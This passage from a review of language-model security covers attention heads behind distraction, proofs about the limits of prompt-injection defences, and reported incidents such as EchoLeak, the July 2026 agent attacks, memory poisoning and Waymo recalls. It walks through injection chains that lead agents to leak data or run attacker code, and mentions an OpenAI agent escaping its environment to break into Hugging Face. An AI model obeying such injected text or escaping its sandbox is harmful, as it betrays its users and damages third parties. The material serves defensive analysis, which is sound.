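Readings, changes to the text and changes to the hidden states all support the role account for gpt-oss-20b. For Qwen3-30B, only the readings fit it. Neither study took the causal test as far on gpt-oss-120b or Nemotron-3-Nano as on gpt-oss-20b.

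### Heads that respond to irrelevant text

Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, looked for the parts of a network that let irrelevant text interfere with an answer. They studied attention heads, the parallel units that carry out attention within each layer. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers. At each position, a head mixes content using attention weights that add up to 1, then adds the mix to the hidden state. The hidden state at the last position determines the next token.

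The five models were Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Pythia-6.9B and the older GPT-2 XL. All were base models, trained to continue text but not trained further as chat assistants. One test prompt is "The capital of Germany is". Putting "Computers are useful" in front of it lowers the model's score for "Berlin" by 1.1, which cuts the odds of "Berlin" to about a third relative to any word whose score stays the same. A longer sentence about computers lowers the score by 2.3, and a sentence that states the right answer raises it by 4.8.

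To find the heads involved, Kukreja and colleagues gave each head an intrusion score:

s = average of a × max(0, c₀ − c₁)

Here a is the share of the head's attention from the last position that goes to the irrelevant text. The head's direct contribution to the right answer's score is c₀ without that text and c₁ with it. Suppose a head puts 30% of its attention on the irrelevant text and its contribution falls from 0.5 to 0.1. Its score on that example is 0.3 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.12. A head that puts no attention on the irrelevant text scores 0, even if its contribution falls.

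Kukreja and colleagues separated what each high-scoring head takes from the irrelevant text from what it takes from everything else. The irrelevant text added support for words such as "computers", but it directly removed almost none of the support for "Berlin". "Berlin" lost support because the head drew less support for it from the question.

The score only identifies heads whose behaviour changes alongside the error. To test whether these heads contribute to the error, Kukreja and colleagues replaced the outputs of the 20 highest-scoring heads with their outputs from a run without the irrelevant text. With an irrelevant paragraph of about 100 tokens, this restored between 22.5% and 73.6% of the right answer's lost score, depending on the model. Replacing the outputs of 20 random heads restored at most 3.7%. This suggests that the high-scoring heads contribute to the error, but the repair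 requires knowing in advance which text is irrelevant so that the prompt can also be run without it.

### How much accuracy returns

A simpler intervention, which needs no second run, blocks the chosen heads' attention from the last position to the context and scales up their attention to the remaining positions. If a head had given 20% of its attention to the context, its other attention weights are multiplied by 1/0.8 = 1.25.

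Kukreja and colleagues used simple factual questions to choose about ten heads to mask in each of four models, leaving out heads that the model relies on to use helpful text. They then applied the same masks to two sets of mathematics problems, to questions that require combining documents (HotpotQA) and to medical questions (PubMedQA). Masking these heads recovered, on average, 57% of the accuracy lost to distractors. Masking 20 heads, including some that the model also relies on to use helpful text, recovered only 30.5%, so the benefit doesn't come simply from ignoring more of the context.

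For comparison, they replaced the entire hidden state at the last position in one late layer with its counterpart from a run without distractors, which recovered 97.6%. This can't serve as a practical repair, but it shows that nearly all of the damage is reversible at that point. The table shows accuracy on HotpotQA with eight irrelevant passages.

| Model | No distractors | With distractors | About ten heads masked | Hidden state replaced |
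|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68% | 18% | 47% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 72% | 24% | 58% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72% | 22% | 52% | 52% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 42% | 18% | 38% | 42% |

The results vary a lot around the average. With four irrelevant passages instead of eight, the mask left Llama at 44% and lowered Qwen from 50% to 46%. Recovery on PubMedQA is 63.3% in the main results but 45.3% when calculated only from conditions with results for all three interventions. Using the lower figure would reduce the overall average from 57% to about 52%.

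The explanation also fits some models better than others. On the factual questions, a similar mask made the right answer more likely for Mistral, Pythia and GPT-2 XL. The mask made it slightly less likely for Llama when the irrelevant text was long, and had no clear effect for Qwen. It is therefore uncertain why masking helped Llama and Qwen so much on HotpotQA.

Someone has to specify which part of the input counts as context, and the mask then blocks the chosen heads from all of it, whether or not it is relevant. When a prompt contained both an irrelevant sentence and one that stated the answer, masking the whole context made the right answer less likely for Llama, Mistral and Qwen.

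### One cause or two?

Role confusion concerns the source of a text and intrusion concerns its relevance, which can vary independently. An email may be highly relevant to a user's question even though it comes from a stranger who has no authority to give orders. An old message from the user has authority but may be unrelated to the current question.

Kukreja and colleagues found intrusion in base models, which have not had the chat training that teaches a model to respect roles, so role confusion can't be the general cause of distraction. The heads involved are also mostly the same after that training. The chat version of Llama-3.1-8B shares 13 of its 20 highest-scoring intrusion heads with the base version.

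The reverse is more plausible. An injected command can affect the output only if attention carries its content to the positions where the model writes its answer. A model that attends too much to irrelevant text might therefore be easier to hijack, and text that sounds like the user might receive even more attention.

In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) give some evidence for this link. They measured both attention and role readings in two open-weight chat models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. They compared 2,000 injections per model with 1,000 harmless inputs. The table gives the probability that a signal is higher for a random attack than for a random harmless input, so 0.5 is chance.

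| Signal | Qwen, successful attacks | Qwen, failed attacks | Gemma, successful attacks | Gemma, failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention moves away from the user's task | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Outside text reads as system text | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Probe trained to recognise injections | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

Attention and role readings were both stronger in attacks that succeeded. Readings from the probe trained to recognise injections were weaker in those attacks, possibly because a blatant injection is easy both to recognise and to refuse. But recognition doesn't guarantee refusal. Gupta and Tembey cite a study of Qwen3-8B by Dong and colleagues, who examined 634 turns in which a probe had detected an injection. In 47% of them, the model explicitly noted the risk but still failed to defend against it.

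Two signals that rise together may share a cause, or both may respond to the wording of the attacks. The second possibility is a particular concern for Gemma, because the researchers had strengthened 234 of the 569 successful attacks on it by adding an authoritative instruction. The pattern was at least as clear on Qwen, where they had strengthened only 53 of the 800 successful attacks this way.

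Gupta and Tembey did not intervene on either signal, and Kukreja and colleagues did not test adversarial inputs. A direct test would be to mask the intrusion heads in a chat model during an injection attack and measure whether the attack fails more often. Steering the role reading while the same model processes harmless distractors would test the link in the other direction.

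## Mathematical proofs about the limits of defences

Measurements on a few open-weight models can't settle whether a better model could always tell a user's request from an attacker's, but a proof can do so for every system that meets its assumptions. Two recent proofs concern defences against prompt injection, and an earlier one concerns true but misleading examples. The conclusions of all three sound broader than their assumptions allow.

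### The inseparability theorem

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that no ordinary transformer can guarantee protection against prompt injection. The model receives a trusted instruction s followed by untrusted text u. Besides writing text, it makes control decisions, such as whether to refuse, which tools to use and what to store in memory. These decisions may depend on what u means but not on how the attacker encodes it. If u and u′ have the same meaning, then

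C(s, u) = C(s, u′)

where C gives the probability of each control decision. Pant and colleagues call this property semantic-faithful control. A model violates it if it refuses a harmful request but complies once the attacker adds a meaningless suffix.

Their argument starts with how well anyone could tell trusted from untrusted text by looking at the model's internal representations. If P is the distribution of representations for trusted text and Q the distribution for untrusted text, and both kinds of text are equally common, the least possible error is

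½(1 − TV(P, Q))

where TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. With TV = 0.98, the least possible error is ½ × 0.02 = 0.01, or 1%.

For example, suppose that a model has only three internal states:

| State | Share of trusted text | Share of untrusted text |
|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 0% |
| B | 2% | 2% |
| C | 0% | 98% |

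A classifier can always be right about A and C but has to guess on B. Since 2% of the text produces B and half of its guesses are wrong, its error rate is 1%.

Two classifiers with the same 1% error on ordinary text can let through different shares of attacks. If an attacker learns to write text that always produces B, half of the attacks get past a classifier that guesses on B, but none get past one that treats B as untrusted. The second classifier also distrusts 2% of the trusted text.

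*Generalized Bhattacharyya and Chernoff upper bounds on Bayes error using quasi-arithmetic means* (2014) gives a version of the formula for unequal amounts of trusted and untrusted text. If 90% of the text is trusted, the lowest possible error in the example falls to 0.2%. But the classifier that achieves this treats B as trusted, so every attack that produces B gets through.

### Do the internal states overlap?

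The lowest possible error is above zero only if the two distributions overlap. The overlap is easy to prove for the vectors that enter the network, because a word such as "the" gets the same vector in a developer's instruction and in a stranger's email. But control decisions depend on hidden states in later layers, which also reflect the preceding text. For these states, Pant and colleagues assume that the distributions overlap.

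They support the assumption with measurements on Llama 3.1 8B, comparing the hidden states for 300 system prompts with those for 300 user messages. The maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of distance between distributions, was 0.61 at the first layer they examined, 0.91 at layer 8 and 0.76 at the last. They conclude that the distributions overlap substantially at every layer.

Two distributions can have a modest maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) without overlapping at all. *Kernel Mean Embedding Topology* (2025) explains that MMD is a weaker measure than total variation distance. As a sample from a continuous distribution grows, the MMD between the sample and the distribution shrinks towards 0, while the total variation distance stays at its maximum.

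There is also reason to doubt the overlap. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that different prompts almost surely produce different hidden states at the last token in a standard transformer with randomly initialised weights, and that training by gradient descent preserves this. In billions of comparisons on six language models, they found no two prompts with the same state.

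Suppose a product stops users from typing role tags, so the complete input always shows who wrote each part. In principle, the last hidden state then shows it too, so the distributions don't overlap, TV is 1 and the least possible error is 0. The distributions overlap again if an attacker can forge the tags exactly, because the same input could then come from either source. They can also overlap if the software rounds the model's numbers so coarsely that different hidden states become identical.

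This objection weakens the proof more than it weakens the practical worry behind it. A hidden state can contain information that the model doesn't use, and the role probes suggested that tags have much less influence than style.

### No guarantee is not frequent failure

The rest of the argument doesn't depend on the overlap. Attention carries untrusted text into the computation of control decisions, because a model that ignored a user's document could not answer questions about it. An attacker can express any meaning in a vast number of ways, by rephrasing it, translating it, changing characters or adding a meaningless suffix. Training covers only some of these encodings, and a model that decides correctly on those may still decide wrongly on the others. Pant and colleagues conclude that no mechanism inside the shared network can guarantee semantic-faithful control.

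The conclusion depends almost entirely on the argument about encodings. That argument would hold even if the model could identify the source of every word, since the model might still react differently to two versions of the same request. But it is close to the familiar point that a finite number of tests can't prove a general rule.

The last step of the proof, that the model's decisions must differ for some encoding outside the training data, doesn't follow from the premises. A model that refuses every request, for example, makes the same decision for every encoding. The premises support only the weaker conclusion that training on examples can't provide a guarantee.

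Pant and colleagues accept this limit when they discuss the theorem, ruling out perfect prevention but still recommending imperfect defences. The theorem applies equally to a model that fails on half of all encodings and one that fails on one in a trillion. An attacker who tried a thousand random encodings per second would need about 32 years on average to find a failure in the second model. The failure rate therefore matters, but it doesn't determine by itself how safe the model is, because a guided search could be much faster.

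Pant and colleagues also tried five known injection techniques on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and both models refused all five. The attacks did change the length and wording of the refusals, but Pant and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't violate semantic-faithful control. A theorem about guarantees is compatible with both this result and the thousands of successful attacks in the public competitions.

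The theorem also does not apply to designs that enforce a separation between trusted and untrusted text, such as networks that process the two separately, or agents in which a program outside the model decides which tools the model may use.

### The defence trilemma

Pant and colleagues studied defences inside the model. Another approach is a wrapper, a program that rewrites each prompt before the model receives it. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, prove that a wrapper cannot have all of these properties:

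- **Continuity:** similar prompts get similar rewrites.
- **Utility preservation:** the wrapper leaves safe prompts unchanged.
- **Completeness:** every prompt is safe after the wrapper has processed it.

A score f(x) measures how badly the model behaves in response to prompt x, and the prompt is safe if f(x) is below a threshold τ. The theorem assumes that the score varies continuously, that some prompts score below τ and others above it, and that the space of prompts is connected, meaning it isn't split into separate pieces.

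In the simplest case, the prompts are the numbers from 0 to 1, f(x) = x and τ = 0.5. The wrapper D leaves 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged because they are safe. These numbers approach 0.5 and D is continuous, so D(0.5) = 0.5. Its score is 0.5, which is not below the threshold, so the wrapper is not complete.

The general proof follows the same steps:

1. Because D is continuous, the set of prompts it leaves unchanged is closed, meaning that it contains the limit of any sequence of its members.
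2. This set contains every safe prompt, so it also contains every limit of safe prompts.
3. Some limit z of safe prompts is not itself safe. Otherwise the safe region would be both open and closed, which is impossible in a connected space that also contains unsafe prompts.
4. The score of z is exactly τ. It can't be higher, because z is a limit of prompts that score below τ, and it can't be lower, because z is not safe.
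5. The wrapper leaves z unchanged, so the score stays at τ.

Bhatt and colleagues point out that this is harmless if the model's behaviour at the threshold is harmless. In the example, the wrapper D(x) = min(x, 0.5) is continuous, leaves safe prompts unchanged and caps every score at 0.5. If "safe" included the threshold, this wrapper would have all the properties in the list.

### When a whole region stays unsafe

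A stronger theorem shows that, under extra conditions, some prompts stay above the threshold. Suppose the wrapper increases the distance between any two prompts by at most a factor of K. Let ℓ be the largest change in score per unit of distance when the wrapper moves a prompt, and let G be the slope at which the score rises from z into the unsafe region.

Take a prompt x at distance t from z. The wrapper leaves z where it is, so D(x) lies within Kt of z, and the wrapper moves x by at most (K + 1)t. It therefore lowers the score by at most ℓ(K + 1)t. Close to z, the score of x is about τ + Gt if x lies in the steep direction. So if

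G > ℓ(K + 1)

some prompts near z stay unsafe, and they fill a region instead of being isolated points. With G = 5, ℓ = 1 and K = 1, a prompt at distance 0.1 scores about τ + 0.5. The wrapper can remove at most 0.2, which leaves it at τ + 0.3 or above.

The condition holds only if the wrapper moves prompts in directions where the score changes slowly. If it moves them straight down the steepest slope, ℓ is at least as large as G and the theorem does not predict a lasting unsafe region.

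Bhatt and colleagues use the values 5, 1 and 1 for Llama-3-8B, with an imagined wrapper that replaces each unsafe prompt with the nearest safe one. But that wrapper would leave no prompt above the threshold, so if it is continuous, their theorem implies that these values can't all be right.

They also tested the theorem on GPT-3.5 Turbo, with 82 types of prompt arranged on a grid. One smooth wrapper moved prompts almost parallel to the boundary of the safe region. The three types that the theorem predicted would stay unsafe did so, but so did 65 others that it did not predict. Other wrappers made prompts jump towards safer parts of the grid. These left 55 types unsafe when they could move a prompt one step, 3 when they could move it five steps, and none when they could move it eight. These wrappers are not continuous, so the results don't contradict the theorem, but they raise the question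 of why a defence should be continuous.

### Is continuity a fair demand?

Text is discrete, so no prompt lies halfway between two prompts that differ by one letter, and the argument about limits does not apply. A filter may also refuse a prompt instead of rewriting it slightly. In the example with numbers, a wrapper could leave everything below 0.5 unchanged and turn everything else into 0. This wrapper preserves utility and makes every prompt safe, but its output jumps at 0.5.

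Bhatt and colleagues give this example themselves to show that the theorem needs continuity. They say it does not cover blocklists, classifiers or systems that reject prompts. The trilemma therefore does not explain why Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks defeated four filters that block text.

The paper answers the objection that text is discrete partly by noting that some continuous function fits any finite set of observed scores. But this makes only the score continuous, and the theorem also needs a continuous wrapper.

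The other part is a theorem about finite sets of prompts, and it doesn't use continuity. If a wrapper leaves safe prompts unchanged and makes every prompt safe, it must turn two different prompts into the same one. It turns some unsafe prompt u into a safe prompt v and leaves v unchanged, so both become v. The theorem is correct, but it doesn't rule out a complete defence, because such a filter is meant to replace many attacks with one harmless message. Bhatt and colleagues also accept this. Because the wrapper can make different prompts identical, software for detecting attacks has to examine prompts before the wrapper changes them.

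*Geometric Limits of Defense Design*, posted on GitHub by mbhatt1, generalizes the result. It replaces continuity with any assumption, such as limited capacity, that prevents the set of prompts a filter leaves unchanged from exactly matching the safe region. It follows immediately that if the filter leaves every safe prompt unchanged, it must also leave at least one unsafe prompt unchanged. The geometry doesn't establish whether a real filter can match the safe region, which is the harder question.

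Bhatt and colleagues checked about 360 theorems with the proof-checking language Lean. The check confirms that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but it can't confirm that the assumptions describe a real filter.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) deals with filters that refuse harmful prompts. It constructs a language model and a source of harmful prompts that no filter much faster than the model can tell from innocent ones. The prompts hide instructions inside time-lock puzzles, which are cryptographic problems that are quick to create but slow to solve. The model has time to solve them, but the filter doesn't. The proof assumes that such puzzles exist and concerns a model designed for the purpose. It rules out a fast filter that works for every possible model, but not one that works for a particular product.

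*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) makes an informal argument that relies on neither continuity nor cryptography. Suppose an email appears to quote the user's approval for sending a file. The agent should send the file only if the quotation is real, but the text is the same if it is forged. A fixed rule that reads only the text must therefore either accept some forgeries or block some legitimate requests. The trilemma's score f(x) doesn't capture this problem because it depends only on the prompt. An agent that can check with the user can avoid this problem.

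### True examples that mislead

Context can also mislead a model when every statement in it is true. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification*. They asked GPT-2, an early language model, to complete a sentence about Rafael Nadal's best sport, and it correctly answered "tennis". They then added copies of a true sentence before the prompt, each saying that Nadal is not good at basketball. The 12-layer version switched to "basketball" after two copies, the 24-layer after eight and the 36-layer after eleven.

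To explain why deeper models resist longer, Li and colleagues analysed a simplified transformer that has only attention layers and omits the step that turns attention scores into weights that add up to 1. The model has to label points, which are lists of d numbers, as +1 or −1 according to which side of a flat boundary they lie on. The boundary differs between tasks but stays near an average position, which the model can memorise during training. In each training task, the model sees n correctly labelled points and then has to label a new one.

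In the test, the context instead contains N copies of one misleading example. This is the point on the boundary closest to the new point, with the opposite label. Like the sentence about basketball, it is very similar to the question but suggests the wrong answer. (A point exactly on the boundary has no correct label, so Li and colleagues treat it as the limit of correctly labelled points just across the boundary.)

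Each layer of this transformer can perform one step of gradient descent, a standard method that repeatedly adjusts an estimate to reduce its error. Here the estimate is the position of the boundary. The model starts from the memorised position and adjusts it to fit the examples in its context, once per layer. Li and colleagues prove that the best step size in training is roughly

1/(nL)

where L is the number of layers. A model with more layers, or one trained on longer contexts, therefore takes smaller steps. If N is small compared with n/d^(3/2), the misleading examples hardly move the model from what it memorised. For larger N, the probability of a wrong label is at most

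c₁ − c₂(1 − Nd/(nL))^L

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. (This leaves out a factor in front of Nd/(nL).) The limit rises with the number of misleading examples and falls with more layers or longer training contexts.

Suppose that Nd/n is 0.5 and the missing factor is 1. The term (1 − Nd/(nL))^L is then 0.50 with one layer, 0.56 with two and 0.60 with eight. Each extra layer raises it by less, and it never exceeds 0.61. Doubling the length of the training contexts raises the term to 0.75 with a single layer.

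The theorem gives an upper bound on the error, so a smaller bound does not prove that the error is smaller. The proof also shows that a transformer can carry out gradient descent in this way, but not that training produces such a transformer.

Experiments partly address these gaps. Li and colleagues trained simplified transformers with d = 20 and between 10 and 40 examples per context. Accuracy fell towards 50% as they added misleading examples, but it fell more slowly in deeper models and in those trained on longer contexts. Among networks with GPT-2's full architecture, deeper ones also did better. However, the theorem requires n to be at least on the order of d², which is 400 here, so the experiments show that the pattern extends beyond the theorem's conditions but don't test the theorem where those conditions hold.

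The results on the released GPT-2 models are weaker evidence about depth, because the deeper models are also wider and have more parameters. Across four kinds of facts, the deeper models needed more misleading sentences on average before they gave the wrong answer. These averages exclude the most robust answers, because Li and colleagues left out cases in which they could not mislead the model with any number of sentences that fit in its context.

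Depth alone doesn't protect against other attacks. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, studied similar transformers when an attacker slightly changes the new point instead of the examples. Ordinary training can't achieve the best possible robustness to this attack, even with unlimited data. Adversarial training can come arbitrarily close to that robustness on new tasks if the model has enough layers and sees enough examples, but it may make the model less accurate when there is no attack. Kumano also cites a result by Anwar and colleagues that an attacker who can edit the examples can make a transformer output any value.

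### What a designer can learn from each

If a defence withstands 3,000 attacks drawn at random from a large collection, its failure rate on the whole collection could still be as high as about 0.1% (at 95% confidence). That limit doesn't apply to attacks outside the collection, but a proof can cover those too.

Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, proves a guarantee for agents that, as soon as they read untrusted text, permanently lose access to the tools an injection could make them use. The proof shows that such an agent leaks nothing that an otherwise identical agent wouldn't leak if its model never obeyed untrusted text. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes software for running agents, with a computer-checked guarantee about how information flows through it. One version of the guarantee holds even if the attacker chooses all the untrusted inputs.

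Impossibility proofs can also help designers avoid pursuing a combination of properties that no system can have. A designer who builds a wrapper under the trilemma's assumptions has to give up at least one of the properties, and refusing suspicious prompts outright may sacrifice the least.

Designers can rarely learn from a proof how often a system will fail, how much effort an attack takes or how much useful work a defence blocks. They need experiments to measure these things and to check whether the proof's assumptions hold in a real product. Dongol's guarantee, for instance, assumes that each injection causes a single tool call and that the model obeys injections on a schedule fixed in advance, but attackers may find injections that violate both assumptions. Similarly, the minimax regret theorem assumes an adversary that the methods available in the maze experiments could only approximate.

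## Reports from systems in use

Laboratory tests and proofs don't show how often people who rely on a product run into these failures. Reports from products in use are better evidence of this, but they describe very different events. Security researchers attack a live product to show that an attack works, criminals attack real victims, and sometimes a system misreads its surroundings with no attacker involved. A researcher's demonstration proves that the product was vulnerable, but it doesn't prove that anyone was harmed. An accident is weak evidence of how the system would cope with an attacker.

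Databases of AI incidents sometimes record demonstrated attacks as real ones. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an incident monitor that uses AI to write its descriptions. Its entry *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026) concerns a weakness that OpenAI patched in December 2025, and says that "incidents of data theft had already occurred". But *ZombieAgent*, the account by Radware, the security company that found the weakness, describes demonstrations. The monitor's software apparently counted a researcher's test as a theft. Another entry, *ChatGPT Connectors Vulnerability Enables Zero-Click Data Theft via Poisoned Documents* (2025), includes an AI-written explanation that treats a demonstrated attack that "could have been used maliciously" as a sign of realised harm. Counting such entries as crimes would overstate the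 total. The OECD warns that these texts do not represent its official views.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025, the security company Aim Security found a way to steal data through Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that answers employees' questions using their emails and documents. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe an attack with four stages:

1. The attacker emails an employee. The email looks like ordinary business text but contains instructions for Copilot.
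2. The employee later asks Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieves the email along with other material.
3. Copilot follows the instructions, looks for sensitive information and encodes it in its answer.
4. The employee's software automatically makes a web request that carries the information to the attacker.

The attacker needed no account at the company. Copilot could read any email or file the employee could open, so any of these might leak. Copilot could not send emails by itself, but the automatic request could carry the data out instead. The attack got past Microsoft's filter for prompt injections and its two restrictions on outside links and images.

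Microsoft published the flaw on June 11, 2025 in the CVE list, an international register of software vulnerabilities. According to the copy at GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, Microsoft rated the severity 9.3 out of 10, while analysts at the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Both judged that an attacker could work remotely, without any privileges or any action by the user, although the employee does have to use Copilot at some point for it to retrieve the email. Microsoft's score was higher because it assumed that the attack could reach beyond the vulnerable component and alter some data, while the US analysts assumed neither.

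These scores measure how bad a successful attack could be. The register has a separate field for evidence of actual attacks, where the US cybersecurity agency CISA entered "none" on June 14, 2025. Microsoft also said that nobody had exploited the flaw, according to heise's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents*. Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so Microsoft is in the best position to look for past attacks, but outsiders can't easily check its claim. GCVE also shows a statistical forecast of exploitation, which isn't evidence that an attack took place. The forecast still stood at 7% in November 2026, long after Microsoft had fixed the flaw.

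Microsoft began work on a fix in spring 2025 and completed it in May by changing its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. For about four months after Aim Security discovered the flaw, anyone else who found it could have used it. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, but they report no evidence that attackers used it. It worked against a real product, and the only people reported to have extracted data with it are the researchers who tested it.

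### Demonstrations in July 2026

Researchers published several more attacks on AI agents in July 2026. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counts four teams in about ten days and argues that they all found the same flaw. The attacks had similar consequences because each agent had access to something valuable, but the weaknesses were in different places, and a better language model would have fixed only some of them.

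Manifold Security examined Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets Anthropic's model Claude act in a user's browser. The Hacker News (2026) reports that another extension with access to the Claude website can trigger one of nine fixed tasks as if the user had clicked on it. Three of these tasks read the user's Gmail, latest Google document or calendar. By default, the user has to approve the task, but a setting called "Act without asking" removes that step. Manifold rated the flaw's severity 7.7 out of 10 with the approval step and 9.6 without it.

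Manifold reported this flaw and a related one on May 21. Anthropic acknowledged both the next day and then closed both reports. It said that an earlier report already covered the underlying problem, and that the related flaw involved only tasks that users had told Claude to run unattended. The Hacker News unpacked the version that Anthropic released on July 7 and found that both flaws remained. As of July 14, Anthropic had not responded publicly. The check by The Hacker News makes the evidence stronger than a security company's announcement alone. However, Manifold demonstrated only that a script can start a task, and stealing someone's email would take several more steps.

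Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, found a weakness in ChatGPT's Workspace Agents, which companies use to build their own agents. Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026) describes how an employee who clicked a prepared link would unknowingly create an agent that took orders from an attacker. The agent could use every application the employee had connected to ChatGPT, such as email and cloud storage, without asking for approval. Zenity tried a dozen scenarios, including one in which the agent sent phishing messages to colleagues and so created more agents. It told OpenAI on June 4, and OpenAI fixed the flaw within four days by removing the link feature that made the attack possible. The fix supports Zenity's claim that the flaw existed, but the description of what an attacker could have done with it comes from Zenity's own tests.

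Ayush Paul got Claude's chat assistant to reveal what it remembered about a user. Willison (2026) reports that Anthropic had restricted which web addresses Claude could open, so that a malicious page could not simply tell it to send data somewhere. But Claude could still follow links on a page it had already opened, and Paul built a site that extracted the user's name, home city and employer through Claude's choice of links. Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally. It paid no reward and stopped Claude from following such links.

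The fourth case concerns Kiro, a programming tool from Amazon Web Services (AWS) that can edit files by itself. According to Adversa AI's *Top Agentic AI security resources* (2026), researchers at Intezer showed that hidden text on a web page could make Kiro change its own settings and run an attacker's software with the developer's privileges. AWS's bulletin *CVE-2026-10591* (June 2, 2026) attributes the flaw to insufficient restrictions on which files Kiro can write to, and advises users to install version 0.11, which fixes it.

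Adversa AI writes that the July attacks always entered through content that the agent read, never through code that the attacker ran. That fits Paul's site and the Kiro page, where the model took a stranger's text as a reason to act. It doesn't fit Claude for Chrome, where the attacker needs a script in the browser and writes no instructions. The instructions are Anthropic's own, and the extension's ordinary software mistakes the script for the user. Manifold classes this as indirect prompt injection, but it found the same result with three Claude models because the fault is not in the model. Zenity's attack falls between these cases, because the attacker did write the instructions but ChatGPT's software passed them on as if they came from the employee. Even a model that perfectly respected the source of every message would have received the wrong source.

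### Attacks by criminals and companies

There is much less public evidence of criminal use. In August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools to target AI agents this way. Developing a tool shows intent, but to establish a successful attack, investigators would need a victim, the text that the agent read, and evidence that the agent acted on it. The researchers' demonstrations cannot provide this evidence, however easy they make the attacks look.

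The most specific count of prompt injection outside tests comes from Microsoft's security researchers, who reported in February 2026 on 60 days of email and other security data. They found 50 attempts by 31 companies in 14 industries to plant lasting instructions in the memory of AI assistants, according to Roval AI's *Agent memory poisoning*. The companies were ordinary businesses, including financial firms, healthcare providers and a security vendor. One method was a button on a web page that offered to summarise the page with AI.

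Microsoft named the practice AI Recommendation Poisoning, according to AlgeriaTech's *When AI Agents Remember Malicious Instructions*. The name suggests the companies wanted assistants to favour them in later answers. An assistant that obeys such an instruction mistakes a company's words for its user's wishes, so this is prompt injection even if nobody commits a crime. The figure of 50 counts attempts, not how many assistants stored the instructions or how many users got different advice as a result. AlgeriaTech also points out that a planted memory can take effect days or weeks later, which makes the damage hard to trace to its source.

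Attacks on AI agents are also easy to confuse with attacks by them. Adversa AI lists a case in which an OpenAI agent escaped from its closed-off environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in more than 17,000 logged actions. Willison calls the incident an accident. Hugging Face was a victim, but the case isn't evidence that criminals hijack agents with hidden text.

### Robotaxis and closed roads

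The clearest official records of a system misreading its context without an attacker concern Waymo's driverless taxis. In June 2026, the US road safety regulator NHTSA announced a recall of 3,871 of them. Tuoi Tre News' *Waymo to recall over 3,800 robotaxis* (2026) attributes the recall to a software problem that could make a car enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that some cars had driven past ramp closure signs.

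The problem came up again in November, when California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's robotaxis from the state's freeways and called them an "imminent hazard to public safety". The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that the department acted because three cars had entered closed construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions and another had tried to get past a police car that was holding back traffic. Days later, Waymo filed two more recalls, covering 4,488 vehicles, its entire driverless fleet (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One recall concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane problem and was still developing a remedy for it.

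These records establish that the software was at fault. ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) describes it as unable to recognise construction zones and ramp closures, while Waymo spoke of "an area of improvement". Neither description identifies which step failed:

- The sensors may not have registered the signs and barriers, in which case the software lacked the context it needed.
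- The software may have registered them but treated them as irrelevant to the car's lane, which would be contextual misinterpretation.
- It may have recognised the closure but calculated that driving on was safer than stopping, which would be an error of planning.

The descriptions also leave open whether the faulty part was a neural network or a rule written by an engineer, and whether RL played any role in training it. A human driver could have read the signs, so there was enough information on the road, but that doesn't show how much of it reached the part of the software that made the decision.

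Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin while the buses had their red lights flashing and their stop arms out. Waymo recalled the software in December 2025 and said that it had fully installed the corrected version by November 17, 2025. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that NHTSA began examining the fix on November 6, 2026, because most of the reported incidents had happened after the installation date. The correction therefore did not eliminate the problem, though it may have made it rarer.

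### Reinforcement learning agents in use

Few attacks on deployed RL agents have been publicly reported. The closest case is in Go, where human experts learned the cyclic attack on KataGo and used it to beat several Go programs. The attackers in the Agentgateway case were researchers running a test, who used an argument to get a jailbreak past a filter with an RL-trained model.

The lack of reports is poor evidence of safety, because several things would keep such attacks out of public view. Companies rarely disclose which parts of a product they trained with RL, and an outsider who sees a bad decision can't tell whether a learned policy, a fixed rule or a faulty sensor caused it. Vulnerability registers suit flaws that a company can name and patch, but an adversarial policy exploits patterns in the network's learned behaviour and may leave no separate bug to register. An operator whose agent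 loses to an unusual opponent might also attribute the loss to bad luck. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT have had some RL training, but reports about them do not separate its effect from other causes.

### Why case reports give no failure rate

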